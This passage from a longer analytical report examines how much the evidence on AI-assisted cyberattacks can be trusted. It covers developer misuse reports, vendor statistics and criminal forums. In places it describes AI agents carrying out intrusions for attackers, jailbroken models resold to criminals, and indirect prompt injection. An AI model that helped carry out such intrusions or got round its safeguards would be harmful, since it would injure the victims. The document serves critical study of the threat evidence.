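Published indicators would have settled less than the argument suggests, though. Investigators can use an internet address to confirm that a break-in happened and link it to others, but not to tell whether a person or a model typed the commands. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, asked for information about AI's role: prompts, code samples, failures, and how often humans had to intervene. Anthropic could have summarized some of this without helping other attackers. The number of Claude's reported findings that turned out to be false would have been especially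 useful.

Some critics doubted that the attack could have worked as described. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked why models would obey attackers 90% of the time when everyone else had to put up with flattery, refusals and hallucinations. This doubt was reasonable in November 2025 but is weaker now. Sophos found AI agents in May 2026, and because that evidence came from the victim's side, it makes the general method much easier to believe, though it doesn't confirm the details of GTG-1002. Even at the time, Murray was less surprised than Tentler, since many of the tasks in a break-in resemble the programming that people already used Claude Code for.

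Ars Technica also reported that many researchers compared AI to Metasploit, a hacking toolkit that has been useful for decades without making attacks much more severe. The article asked how useful the automation was if so few attacks succeeded, and whether humans would have done better. Nobody can answer the second question, because there is no record of how often human teams get into similar targets. AI can also greatly increase the number of victims even if its success rate is low. Suppose an operator working by hand could attack three organisations and get into one, while the same operator using AI could attack 30 and get into four. The success rate would fall from 33% to 13%, but the number of victims would quadruple.

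Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose an American model whose maker was likely to catch them, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. That is possible, but the hackers tried to hide what they were doing from Claude, and they may also have chosen it for convenience.

Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem* argues against dismissing misuse reports. Forrester, a research and advisory company, says that cynicism leaves security teams unprepared, because only the AI companies can see early attempts at misuse. It adds that people who had spent years demanding more openness about breaches were now sneering at a company that had volunteered some. Forrester calls the reports marketing but thinks they are useful anyway. That seems right for the claim that attackers are using agents in real intrusions, which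 Anthropic was well placed to observe. The argument gives less support to the 80 to 90% figure, or to Anthropic's suggestion that its findings probably hold for other leading models, whose use it could not see.

Anthropic's most doubtful inference in the report is that less experienced and less well-funded groups might now be able to carry out attacks on this scale. It may well be right, but its evidence came from a well-funded state group that had built its own software for the purpose.

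### 832 banned accounts

A single case can't reveal a trend, but in June 2026 Anthropic published a study of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru and colleagues sorted these attackers' use of AI by MITRE ATT&CK technique. They chose the accounts from all those banned for such activity in that year because there was enough detail about what each user did to match it to ATT&CK. This selection probably favours heavy users over people who tried something once.

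For each account they summarised the activity, extracted the techniques from the summary and gave the user a risk score out of 100. The score has three parts:

- **Threat**, up to 35 points: how clear the user's intent is, how skilled they seem and how they try to avoid detection. Claude grades the skill from the user's prompts and tools.
- **Vulnerability**, up to 35 points: how far the model can help with the requested harm, and which interface the user chose. Coding agents and direct programming access score highest because they can automate actions.
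- **Impact**, up to 30 points: the actual or potential consequences, as judged by classifiers and investigators.

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply such components, since an attack with any essential ingredient missing will fail. Guru and colleagues deliberately add them. For example, a skilled user with obvious criminal intent who builds working malware but has no known victim might score 28, 28 and 0 on the three parts. Multiplying these scores gives zero, but adding them gives 56, so the account gets an investigator's attention before anyone is hurt. A clumsy fraudster who gets little help from the model but robs someone might score 10, 10 and 25, for a total of 45, and would rank below the user with no known victim.

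That is sensible for deciding whom to investigate first, and the study says the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, although it got into only a handful of its 30 targets. The scores don't measure uplift either, because the formula doesn't compare the user with the same person working without AI. The study sometimes treats them as a measure of uplift anyway.

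The study's main finding is that the share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations more easily, but such a rise could have several causes.

The first is that attackers really did move to more dangerous work, and the study has some evidence for this apart from the score. Requests for help finding accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% and those for automated data theft rose by 6.2%, while requests for help developing attack tools fell by 12% and those for phishing fell by 8.6%. These changes all suggest a shift towards work inside networks that attackers have already entered. But they are fairly small, and the median number of techniques per account stayed at 16. Only 54 of the 832 users had help moving between machines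 inside a victim's network, the best single marker of a high score.

Better detection could also have raised the share, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. The classifiers help both to find the accounts and to score them, so better ones could raise the share at either step. If a new classifier recognises more of what a user is doing, the same behaviour can earn more points. Better models might also raise scores, because a model that can give more help adds to the second component. The potential for harm would then have grown even if attackers were asking for the same things.

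The cut-off also makes the change look larger. If the scores follow a bell curve, a shift of about 0.58 standard deviations is enough to raise the share above the cut-off from 33.5% to 56.1%. If the standard deviation were 10 points, for example, the average score would have risen by about 6 points out of 100. Reporting that rise would describe the same data but attract much less attention.

The study also states that more attackers are using AI. That is very likely true, but a sample of accounts picked for their detail can't establish it.

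### Verizon's reading of the same accounts

Anthropic gave 11 months of this data to Verizon, the telecommunications company, which publishes one of the most widely used yearly studies of data breaches. The *2026 DBIR* (2026) covers 793 of the accounts and draws the calmer conclusion that AI mostly helps attackers automate and scale up methods that defenders already know how to detect.

Verizon's analysts checked whether attackers were using AI for unusual techniques. For each observed technique, they counted the known hacking tools and malicious programs that already use it, assuming that a technique with few tools is rare in practice. The median count was 55. Fewer than 2.5% of the techniques were rare by this measure, meaning that at most one known program used them.

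They also reported that fewer than 1% of the 793 users, or at most seven people, had a high or critical risk rating. Nearly all of the users in the "medium or higher" group were rated medium, so the rise from 33% to 56% mostly consists of users moving from low to medium.

The two accounts can be reconciled because they measure different things. Guru and colleagues assess how worrying each user is, while Verizon assesses how unusual the techniques are, and an attacker can become much more worrying while using only ordinary techniques. GTG-1002, for example, used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. It stood out because an AI agent chained those techniques together. MITRE ATT&CK has no entry for this chaining, so Verizon's measure could not detect it. Verizon's analysts note that "rare" can only refer to techniques already in the catalogue.

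The 2.5% figure is also weak evidence about uplift, because a beginner who could never have written malware gains a great deal from a model that writes ordinary malware. Verizon similarly warns that AI lowers the barrier for less sophisticated attackers.

Its analysts tried to connect AI use to results. Phishing made up 44% of the techniques for getting into a network that users sought help with, but in Verizon's separate data on breaches, the share that began with phishing had barely changed in several years. The analysts suggested that AI might not be raising phishing's success rate against organisations. This check is useful because it includes evidence from victims, but phishing's share could stay flat even if phishing were succeeding more often. If AI made phishing and every other method of entry 50% more successful, breaches would rise by half and phishing's share would not change.

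The two periods also overlap by only eight months. The accounts run from March 2025 to February 2026, while the breaches in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) took place between November 2024 and October 2025, according to its web page. Verizon warned that its assessment of AI might be obsolete by the time it was published.

### The September 2026 report

Three months after the study of banned accounts, Anthropic again reported on individual cases, warning that they "aren't typical misuse". Page counts are therefore a poor guide to how common each kind of misuse is. The contents list shows 37 pages on cyber operations and four on scams and fraud. By contrast, the FBI's complaints for 2025 included heavy losses to AI-related investment scams and hardly any mention of AI in ransomware cases.

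The report tries to assess uplift by looking at speed, scale and depth, and gives an example of each. For speed, one intruder went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. For scale, one criminal attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days. For depth, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage stole the software kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out its design and suppliers.

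These are observations of what attackers did with AI, and Anthropic has no similar cases without AI to compare them with. Its claim that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier is therefore a judgement. The claim is plausible for the activist with the stolen keys, who, working alone, tracked 42 targets and got into at least 14. It is harder to judge for criminals who were stealing data on a large scale before they had AI agents.

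CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* opened with the claim that AI has removed the skill advantage of state hackers. The cases in Anthropic's report support the claim that some individuals can now run state-level campaigns. They don't show how many can, because Anthropic probably wouldn't have picked the activists who tried and failed.

Verizon's reassurance about familiar methods may not cover newly discovered software flaws. Exploiting a flaw is a very common technique, so an attack with a brand-new one could still look ordinary on Verizon's scale. Anthropic agrees that none of the operations depended on an entirely novel technique, but one Chinese-speaking group, two of whose members were undergraduates, used Claude to look for unknown flaws in security products and found several that it confirmed in its own laboratory. Another of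 the group's workflows produced more than a dozen possible flaws in one month.

This time Anthropic published indicators of compromise, including internet addresses, domains the attackers controlled and the names of malicious programs, so outsiders can now look for the same attackers in their own records. Anthropic also notes that Microsoft had described one of the Russian group's methods, delivering malware through hotel Wi-Fi, in a July 2026 report. The overlap is good evidence that this part of the operation was real, but the evidence for how much of it AI carried out still comes from Anthropic's logs.

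### Other developers

Unlike Anthropic, Microsoft and Google both offer AI models and run large security businesses, including Google's Mandiant. In principle, they could match an account that asked for malicious code with the intrusion where the code turned up. That would fill the largest gap in developers' evidence, but only for attackers who used the company's own model against one of its own security customers.

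OpenAI's position is more like Anthropic's. It publishes a series called *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, and Forrester treats the two companies' reports as part of the same shift towards openness. Forrester concludes from developers' reports in general that attackers add AI to proven methods such as phishing and gain speed and scale, but don't invent new classes of attack. Verizon reached the same conclusion from Anthropic's accounts, but both rely on attackers whom a developer caught, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. People who use AI in ways that classifiers don't recognise would be missing from all of these reports.

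Counts of published misuse cases can't simply be added up or compared between companies, because each company decides what breaks its rules, how hard to look for violations and which cases to publish. A company might publish more cases than another because more criminals use its products or because it has more investigators.

### Why a developer might overstate or understate

The critics of the GTG-1002 report mostly assumed that Anthropic had reasons to exaggerate. Daniel Card, a security researcher quoted in heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, called it "a marketing stunt". A report that a model can do the work of ten hackers does advertise the model. In the report, Anthropic also recommends that security teams adopt AI for defence and mentions that its own investigators used Claude extensively on the case. Forrester adds that companies hesitate to buy AI because they don't trust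 it, so a developer gains from being seen to catch and stop criminals.

Developers may also publish reports to influence regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator who was alarmed by the case that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were playing him. The theory is that frightening reports lead to strict rules, which large companies can afford to follow and their smaller or more open competitors can't. LeCun had an interest too, since Meta was a competitor that gave its models away. Forrester sees a nearly opposite motive, to persuade policymakers that developers can police themselves. Either motive is a reason to publish, but a company that wanted strict rules would present the threat as out of control, while one that wanted to police itself would present the threat as something it had dealt with.

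Developers' reasons not to publish get less attention, perhaps because an unpublished case leaves no report to criticise. A company that publishes a case admits that its product helped someone commit a crime and that its safeguards failed for a while. It also creates a dated record of what it knew, which a victim's lawyer might find useful. Customers may wonder whether their own accounts are safe, and attackers may learn how the company caught others. Forrester notes that security companies usually disclose their own breaches only when forced to, and an AI developer could easily behave the same way.

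These pressures affect different parts of a report, so they don't cancel out. The desire for publicity influences which cases a company includes and how it describes them, and encourages words like "first" and "unprecedented". The fear of blame influences how many cases the company includes and how much it reveals about victims and about the time before it noticed the misuse. Companies therefore probably report too few cases, present each as dramatically as the facts allow, and disclose little about the harm done.

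Readers can give more weight to statements that go against the company's interest, such as Klein's remark that humans did the hardest part, or the concession by Guru and colleagues about better detection. They should be more careful with statements that serve it. In September 2026 Anthropic reported finding no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and said Mythos' safeguards greatly reduced the model's ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards may well be that good, but an attacker skilled enough to get past them might also be able to avoid detection. Only Anthropic has the records that could show whether this happened.

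## Statistics published by security companies

A security company's analysts can search the code and logs from a single intrusion for signs of AI, but nobody does this for thousands of attacks at once. To produce statistics, companies often label an attacker as a user of AI and then count everything that attacker does.

### The 80% ransomware paper

The withdrawn MIT Sloan paper used this shortcut. Siegel and colleagues, two of them from MIT Sloan and two from the security company Safe Security, took 2,811 ransomware attacks and found that eight groups they described as using AI had carried out 2,272 of them (80.83%). They don't describe checking any of the attacks for signs of AI.

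Where they present the data, they say that AI-using groups carried out the attacks. In the executive summary, this has become "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". The number moved from a claim about attackers to a claim about what caused the attacks, with no new evidence in between. A correct calculation would need one more quantity for each group:

share of attacks that used AI = (n₁s₁ + n₂s₂ + …) ÷ N

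Here n is the number of attacks by a group, s is the share of those attacks in which it used AI, and N is the total number of attacks. Siegel and colleagues in effect set s to 1 for the eight groups and to 0 for the rest. If s were 0.1 for the eight groups instead, the result would be about 8%. Many ransomware groups also rent their software to outsiders who carry out the break-ins, so a developer's use of AI may be very weak evidence that any one attack involved it.

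The denominator also has a problem, because the 2024 attacks by the "top 10 AI associated" ransomware groups, listed in a later table in the paper, add up to exactly 2,811.

| Group | 2023 | 2024 | Source cited for the group's use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 1,151 | 815 | CISA advisory |
| RansomHub | 117 | 548 | CISA advisory |
| Akira | 250 | 314 | Article predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
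| Black Basta | 223 | 189 | CISA advisory |
| ALPHV (BlackCat) | 346 | 155 | CISA advisory |
| Cactus | 102 | 93 | Article by the security company Darktrace |
| DragonForce | 39 | 84 | Page about one victim by the security company Halcyon |
| FunkSec | 34 | 74 | Article by the security company Check Point |
| Play | 344 | 340 | Not among the eight |
| Medusa | 145 | 199 | Not among the eight |
| **Total** | **2,751** | **2,811** | |

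The "total recorded ransomware events" therefore seem to be the attacks of ten groups that the authors had already linked to AI. The remaining 19% belong to Play and Medusa, which are missing from the list of eight but count as "AI associated" in the list of ten. Using the longer list throughout would have given a result of 100%. (The list of eight also swaps the counts for ALPHV and Black Basta, which the text and the longer table give correctly or at least consistently. The swap doesn't affect the total.)

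The evidence for the labels is weak too. Six of the eight cited sources don't mention AI in their titles, and the paper doesn't identify what in them shows that a group used AI. The four groups with CISA advisories account for three-quarters of the 2,272 attacks. The article on Akira is a forecast for 2025, so it can't establish how the group carried out attacks in 2024. The result also depends heavily on labeling the largest groups correctly. Reclassifying LockBit and RansomHub as non-users of AI would lower the share from 81% to 32%.

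Siegel and colleagues also seem to have counted almost any automation as AI. They describe WannaCry and NotPetya as "AI-powered", but these were worms from 2017, programs that copied themselves between computers by following fixed rules. They treat the Clop ransomware's skipping of unimportant files as a sign of AI, although a short list of file types would have the same effect. They cite a press release from the security company SlashNext about a 1,265% rise in phishing emails since the launch of ChatGPT, but report it as a rise of over 1,000% in *AI-generated* phishing emails.

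### Criticism and withdrawal

The claim became stronger as it spread. In *When Ransomware Meets AI*, Sivesind (2025) wrote on a security news site that AI had "powered" the 2,272 attacks. MIT Sloan promoted the paper in a blog post headlined "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*.

Kevin Beaumont, who had also criticised the GTG-1002 report, objected that the paper labelled almost every major ransomware group as an AI user without evidence. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who halted WannaCry in 2017, pointed out that "used AI" meant only that a group was known to use AI for anything at all, and that the paper never explained how even that was established. He added that several of the groups had stopped operating before 2023. Including them was an embarrassing mistake, but it doesn't affect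 the 80%, because defunct groups such as Maze and Conti appear only as illustrations and add nothing to the 2,272.

Both critics went further and said that many of the groups did not use AI. That is much harder to know, even for people who track these groups closely, because AI help often leaves no trace in a victim's network, as Sophos found. Black Basta's leaked chats also show that at least one of the eight groups discussed using ChatGPT. The safer criticism is that the paper gave no good reason to believe its number.

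MIT Sloan took the paper down and posted a note saying it was being updated, but no update seems to have appeared. According to TechRadar, Siegel told reporters that the paper's main points were that the use of AI in ransomware attacks is increasing, that someone should find a way to measure it, and that companies can prepare. Finding a way to measure AI use is a good idea, but the paper's data don't support the claim that it is increasing. The eight groups carried out 2,262 attacks in 2023 and 2,272 in 2024, and their share of the ten-group total fell from 82% to 81%.

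Hutchins saw the paper as an example of technology companies disguising marketing as academic research, though the title page did show Safe Security's role. The company sells software for estimating cyber risk, and the paper recommends AI-driven estimates of that risk, citing a Safe Security blog post in support. MIT's name probably helped the figure gain acceptance, as Purdue's had helped McAfee's $1 trillion figure.

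### CrowdStrike's 89% increase

CrowdStrike's claim has a similar structure, although it has better evidence for its labels. Its *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) records an 89% increase in "attacks by AI-enabled adversaries". Neither the report's introduction nor its chapter on AI defines an AI-enabled adversary or gives the number of adversaries or attacks behind the percentage.

CrowdStrike's chart of "AI threats" compares the number of incidents in 2024 and 2025 for four groups, and one of the increases is 134%. A few pages later, CrowdStrike reports that Punk Spider, its name for the group behind the Akira ransomware, carried out 198 intrusions in 2025, also a rise of 134%. The chart therefore appears to include every Punk Spider intrusion, whether or not AI was involved. If CrowdStrike calculated the 89% in the same way, that figure is based on all attacks by certain groups.

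CrowdStrike's analysts found that Punk Spider had run scripts written by Google's Gemini to extract passwords from backup software. So Siegel and colleagues may have been right to label Akira, though not for the reason they gave. Neither source gives s, the share of the group's attacks in which it used AI.

The number of attacks by AI-using groups also depends on when CrowdStrike applied the labels. Suppose it knew of 10 such groups in 2024 and 19 in 2025, and each group carried out 100 attacks a year. That count would rise 90%, from 1,000 to 1,900, without any group becoming more active.

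Keeping the same list of groups for both years would avoid this problem but create another, because investigators have more chances to notice AI use by a busy group. If each intrusion had a 1% chance of revealing AI use, a group with 198 intrusions would have an 86% chance of getting the label, and one with 85 would have a 57% chance. A list drawn up at the end of 2025 would therefore over-represent groups that were especially active that year, whose attacks are the most likely to have increased.

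CrowdStrike observes that most of the attackers who adopted AI increased their attack volume, but its AI chapter doesn't compare them with similar attackers who aren't known to use AI. A fair test would need that comparison, because attacks may have been rising generally, and a company also sees more of them when it gains customers.

The report's foreword nevertheless moves straight from the 89% to what AI did, including shortening the time between an intruder's entry and the damage. One relevant measure is breakout time, which is how long criminals take to move from the first computer they enter to another. CrowdStrike's average was 98 minutes in 2021, then 84, 62, 48 and finally 29 in 2025. The decline began before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so AI can't explain all of it. The drop in 2025 was the largest in percentage terms, and AI may have contributed, but the report's detailed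 example of a very fast attempted theft began with someone persuading an employee to grant remote access. CrowdStrike doesn't mention AI in that case. (It describes the fall from 48 to 29 minutes as a 65% increase in speed. It is also a 40% decrease in time, which sounds less dramatic.)

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly in the Last Year, Warns CrowdStrike* opens with the claim that the number of "AI-enabled cyber-attacks" nearly doubled. The next paragraph gives CrowdStrike's own wording, which is different.

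In August 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) introduced a new measure, reporting that detection leads triggered by AI agents had grown 2.5 times as fast as those triggered by humans. A lead is activity that analysts may need to investigate, and a customer's own programming agent could presumably trigger one too. The comparison also doesn't show how many leads there were. If agent-triggered leads rose from 10 to 15 while human-triggered leads rose from 10,000 to 12,000, agent-triggered leads would have grown 2.5 times as fast, but there would be only 5 more of them, compared with 2,000 more human-triggered leads.

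### Counting prompts instead of attacks

Check Point, an Israeli security company, made an even stronger claim in July 2026. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) says that AI once helped attackers prepare and "now it runs the operation". It bases this on individual cases, including a criminal breach of several Mexican government agencies and a developer who used AI to build an 88,000-line attack framework in under a week. A Check Point executive was more cautious, telling Nextgov/FCW that the shift did not yet amount to fully autonomous hacking (Defense One, 2026).

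The report's headline percentages mostly measure things other than attackers' use of AI. The share of prompts classed as "high-risk", meaning that an employee's request to an AI tool could expose sensitive company data, doubled from 2% to 4% in a year. Check Point also found that detections of longer malicious payloads rose about fivefold between March and May, to nearly 1% of observed prompts. It took this as a sign of more indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will read. These attacks target AI systems, but the attackers may not have used AI themselves.

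Another figure follows almost directly from the first, although it sounds alarming. Help Net Security's *AI used to help plan the break-in, now it’s doing the break-in* (2026) reports that between 87% and 93% of organisations had at least one high-risk AI interaction each month. If 4% of prompts are high-risk and each prompt is independent of the others, the chance that an organisation sends at least one high-risk prompt in n prompts is 1 − 0.96ⁿ. That chance reaches 87% at 50 prompts and 93% at 65, and a small office could send that many in a morning.

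Check Point's marketing then exaggerated the company's research. The report gives a high-risk rate of one prompt in 25 overall and about one in 17 (5.91%) for business services, the worst sector. Check Point's promotional page *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape* (2026) has the headline "1 in 17 AI Prompts Carry Serious Data Exposure Risk" without mentioning the sector. *AI Is Running Cyber Attacks, Says Report* (Mousicos, 2026) repeated the one-in-17 figure as a finding about AI prompts in general.

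### Opinions presented as measurements

Surveys can make executives' beliefs look like a count of attacks. The Biggish's *AI-powered attacks hit 60% of enterprises while only 7% deployed defenses* says that 60% of executives *reported* AI-powered attacks against their organisations, but its headline presents the attacks as fact. Most executives cannot tell whether a chatbot wrote a phishing email, so their answers probably depend a great deal on what they have read, including reports by security companies.

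Even if every executive were right, the 60% would be little help in estimating the share of attacks that use AI, because an organisation that is attacked often could truthfully report an AI-assisted attack even if such attacks were rare. The same article cites a Check Point average of 1,968 attacks per organisation per week, or about 100,000 a year. If AI played a part in only one in 10,000 of these, the average organisation would still face about ten AI-assisted attacks a year.

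The contrast with the 7% who had deployed AI defences "at scale" also helps sell such defences. A company can act on this incentive without inventing anything, by asking several questions and putting in the headline whichever true answer makes its product look most necessary.

### Why companies publish, and whom they leave out

Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay argue in *A tale of two cybers* (2021) that public threat reports are primarily marketing for private reports and protection services. Customers can't easily measure how well a security company protects them, so the company advertises its skill by publishing an analysis of an impressive attack. A researcher at the security company Kaspersky described the purpose of such reports as a "PR-coup" that attracts customers and wins the industry's respect.

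Given this incentive, the technical details of a case usually deserve more trust than the percentages in a report's introduction. Rival researchers can often check an analysis of malicious code, and a company that gets it wrong looks incompetent. Nobody outside CrowdStrike can check the 89% figure, so a loose definition does much less damage to the company's reputation.

Marketing also influences which attacks security companies report on. From public statements, earlier research and an interview with a researcher at a security company, Maschmeyer and colleagues identified three things that make a report more likely: a new technique, a prominent victim and a notorious attacker. They predicted that companies would neglect attacks on civil society, meaning activists, journalists and charities, who can rarely afford expensive protection. They then collected 700 public reports from 2009 to 2018,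 629 of them written by security companies. Of those 629, 82 (13%) discussed a threat to civil society, and it was the main subject of only 22.

Those numbers don't prove neglect by themselves, because nobody knows what share of attacks targets civil society. The other 71 reports, written by independent research centres, can't be used to estimate that share because they favour civil society cases, as the paper acknowledges. The evidence about a single attacker is more persuasive. APT28, a Russian military intelligence group, appeared in 57 of the commercial reports, and only 15 of these mentioned civil society. Yet when the security company SecureWorks examined the targets of one APT28 phishing campaign in 2016, 36% belonged to civil society, the second-largest category after the military. Someone who relied on the other commercial reports would have thought the group had little interest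 in activists or journalists.

The reporting on commercial spyware has a similar gap. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found spyware infrastructure in 12 countries in 2012 and 51 in 2018. Only eight of the 629 commercial reports covered the use of such spyware against particular targets.

The study covers a period before attackers had chatbots, but the same selection probably affects statistics about AI in two ways. Security companies prefer to report new techniques, which favours cases involving AI. They also focus on paying customers, which leaves out most private individuals, small charities and small businesses, for whom a convincing AI-written message or cloned voice may matter most.

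The two effects may bias the estimate in opposite directions. Suppose 1,000 attacks hit organisations with security contracts and AI plays a part in 5% of them, while 9,000 hit everyone else and AI plays a part in 30%. The true share is 27.5%, but a security company that investigated every attack on its customers perfectly would report 5%. If the two rates were reversed, the true share would be 7.5% and the company would report 30%. Adding more customers of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not reduce the bias.

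### What only security companies can see

Security companies' reports are still useful despite these problems. Maschmeyer and colleagues themselves describe commercial reports as by far the largest source of data on cyber conflict, and often the only one. Some of the companies' evidence about AI is also much better than their headline statistics.

In August 2025, for example, an attacker slipped malicious packages into a public software library. Their code used AI tools already installed on victims' computers to generate commands for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency. CrowdStrike responded to more than 90 customers whose systems were running the malicious code. Unlike the 89%, this figure counts specific incidents with AI built into the attack, and it doesn't depend on any assumption about who the attacker was. But the incidents all come from one campaign, so they can't represent attacks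 in general.

Check Point had an even more direct view in November 2026, from inside attackers' own consoles. Its report *Inside ARTEX* (2026) describes what analysts learned about criminals' use of ARTEX, an AI platform for penetration testing, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. The analysts could see the goals the attackers had set, the models they had chosen and each step the agents took. *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that in one campaign, the agents produced over 400,000 messages across 292 targets without any instructions from the attacker after the original setup. This is strong evidence about how much the agents did by themselves, but the number of messages, about 1,400 per target, doesn't indicate how many of the targets they got into.

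Check Point also counted 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX, of which 1,608 were live and publicly accessible. Some of these installations may belong to legitimate testers or to people who never attacked anything. In December, The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reported 8,427 exposed consoles, counted by internet address. The two counts may have used different methods, and one installation can change its address, so they may not be comparable, though ARTEX may well be spreading fast. *FBI Warns Hackers Are Weaponizing ARTEX AI Framework to Launch Autonomous Cyberattacks* (Eswar, 2026) reports that the FBI issued a warning about criminal use of ARTEX on 13 November. The warning adds official support, but it came eight days after Check Point's article and may rely partly on the same evidence.

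Security companies also publish findings that make AI look less impressive. CrowdStrike concluded that AI mainly improves established methods, that attackers had not adopted AI agents at scale in 2025, and that less skilled attackers often make mistakes because they can't recognise errors in a model's output. It also studied LAMEHUG, a malicious program that the Russian group APT28 used against Ukraine and that gets commands from a language model while it runs. CrowdStrike found no meaningful increase in effectiveness over traditional malware and thought the group was probably experimenting, although it could easily have presented LAMEHUG as the arrival of AI-powered Russian malware.

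Some of these findings suit the companies' interests. If AI only speeds up familiar attacks, the products that stop those attacks are still worth buying. CrowdStrike's verdict on LAMEHUG is more convincing because a more dramatic one would have been better marketing for the company.

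## What criminals say about their use of AI

Unlike most investigators, criminals usually know whether they used AI. But when they talk about it, they are almost always talking to someone they want something from. A seller on a criminal forum wants a customer's money, an extortionist wants to frighten a victim into paying, and forum members chatting with each other mostly want help or respect. Their reasons for lying or keeping quiet therefore depend on the audience.

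### Adverts to other criminals

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, sellers began advertising chatbots made for crime, such as WormGPT and FraudGPT. They promised a model without guardrails (the restrictions that make a model refuse harmful requests), often one retrained on hacking material. According to Advania's *The rise of AI in cyber threats*, such products cost between tens and hundreds of dollars a month. The number of adverts does not reliably measure how much criminals use AI.

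*Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (Herley and Florêncio, 2009) explains why adverts like these are poor evidence. It examines chat channels where people traded stolen card numbers and passwords at implausibly low prices. In one exchange, someone valued 40,000 financial accounts, supposedly containing $10 million, at less than $500. A thief who could empty those accounts would do so, or would find a partner to do it for a reasonable cut.

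Their explanation was that the channels were full of "rippers", who take a buyer's money and deliver nothing. Buyers can't tell a ripper from an honest thief, so they offer less to everyone, and the sellers with good merchandise leave. Herley and Florêncio borrowed this argument from the economist George Akerlof, who had applied it to used cars. In its simplest version, the quality q of the goods is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Sellers accept any price above q, and buyers would pay up to 1.5q if they could see the quality. But they can't, so they have to judge by the average:

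- At a price p, only goods with a quality below p are for sale.
- The average quality of those goods is p/2.
- For that quality, buyers will pay at most 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p, which is less than p.

This is true at every price, so nobody trades, even though every item has a willing buyer. Real markets don't collapse so completely, because some buyers are naive and others have no alternative. Herley and Florêncio concluded that criminals with skills and reliable partners deal privately, leaving the open channels to newcomers and the people who cheat them. So very little money can pass through a busy channel. Asking prices are also unreliable. Sellers quoted $80 for sending a million spam emails, but researchers who got inside one spam network saw 350 million emails bring in only $2,731.88. Sending them at the quoted price would have cost $28,000.

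Criminal chatbots fit this argument fairly well. The seller knows whether the product is a specially trained model or an ordinary one with a new name, while the buyer sees only the text it produces. But a subscriber can try the chatbot and cancel after a month, and a forum that punishes cheats can make trade safer than it was on those channels. The argument is therefore a good reason to examine the products, but it doesn't prove that they are all fake.

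People who have examined the AI services sold to criminals were mostly unimpressed. Advania, an IT company, describes many of them as resold access to jailbroken mainstream models, meaning models prompted to bypass their restrictions, and the custom-built ones as underwhelming. In 2023, Zilong Lin and colleagues studied 212 such services and found that they ran on only eight underlying ones. Counting the adverts would have overstated the number of different products about 26 times. The services did work to some extent, since Lin's team used them to produce phishing emails and basic malicious code.

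*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of criminal forums by researchers at Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde, describes a message from people who claimed to be the developers of one much-publicised AI product. They had built it on GPT-J, a free model that anyone could download, and wrote that people could get equal or better results by jailbreaking ChatGPT. Sellers who criticise their own product would normally deserve some trust, but these sellers were leaving the market and complaining about their treatment in the press, so they also had a reason to look harmless. Their admission is believable because sceptical forum members had been saying the same thing for some time.

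Sellers can profit from lying in an advert when buyers can't check the product before paying, and "AI" is a useful word for this because so many buyers have read about it. Hughes and colleagues found sellers promoting quite trivial tools as made with AI. They also saw an increase in obvious scams in 2026, many of which offered access to Claude that the buyer never received. The owner of a tool that really works has a reason not to advertise it, because they may earn more by using it than by selling it to competitors. For both reasons, advertised products tend to sound better than they are.

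Herley and Florêncio argue that defenders attract new criminals when they publicise inflated estimates of what criminals earn. These newcomers make little money but cause a lot of trouble. Something similar may have happened with criminal chatbots. Security companies and journalists wrote a great deal about WormGPT, and many of the forum posts about these chatbots came from people asking for free access.

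### Threats to victims

An extortionist gains by lying when the victim can't find out the truth in time. Extortion groups run leak sites, where they name their victims and threaten to publish their data. A company named on one may need days to work out whether any data was stolen. If the demand is small, paying may cost less than investigating. Nobody believes a group that bluffs too often, but this matters less to a new group, which has no reputation to lose.

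Extortionists also have reason to keep some real attacks off their leak sites. A victim who pays quickly may never be listed, because staying off the site was part of what the victim paid for. Leak sites therefore omit some of the most successful attacks, in addition to listing some that never happened.

Even established groups post false claims. In June 2024 LockBit announced that it had stolen data from the US Federal Reserve, but the files it released had been stolen from Evolve Bank & Trust, a much smaller institution in Arkansas. Earlier that year a group called Mogilevich claimed to have robbed several well-known companies, including the games developer Epic Games. It then said that it had made the attacks up and that its members were professional fraudsters. They had wanted publicity so that they could cheat other criminals, who thought they were buying ransomware from a successful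 gang. Extortionists can therefore use a list of victims to advertise as well as to threaten, and they may list companies they never attacked.

FunkSec is the most important case for AI. The group introduced itself on a forum in October 2024 and opened a leak site in December. According to Check Point's *Meet FunkSec*, it soon listed more than 85 claimed victims. SC Media (2025) puts 85 of these in December alone, more than any other ransomware group claimed that month. Check Point concluded that the operators had probably used AI to develop their malware, and its headline described the group as "Powered by AI". A reader could easily conclude that AI had allowed an unknown group to overtake every other ransomware group in a month.

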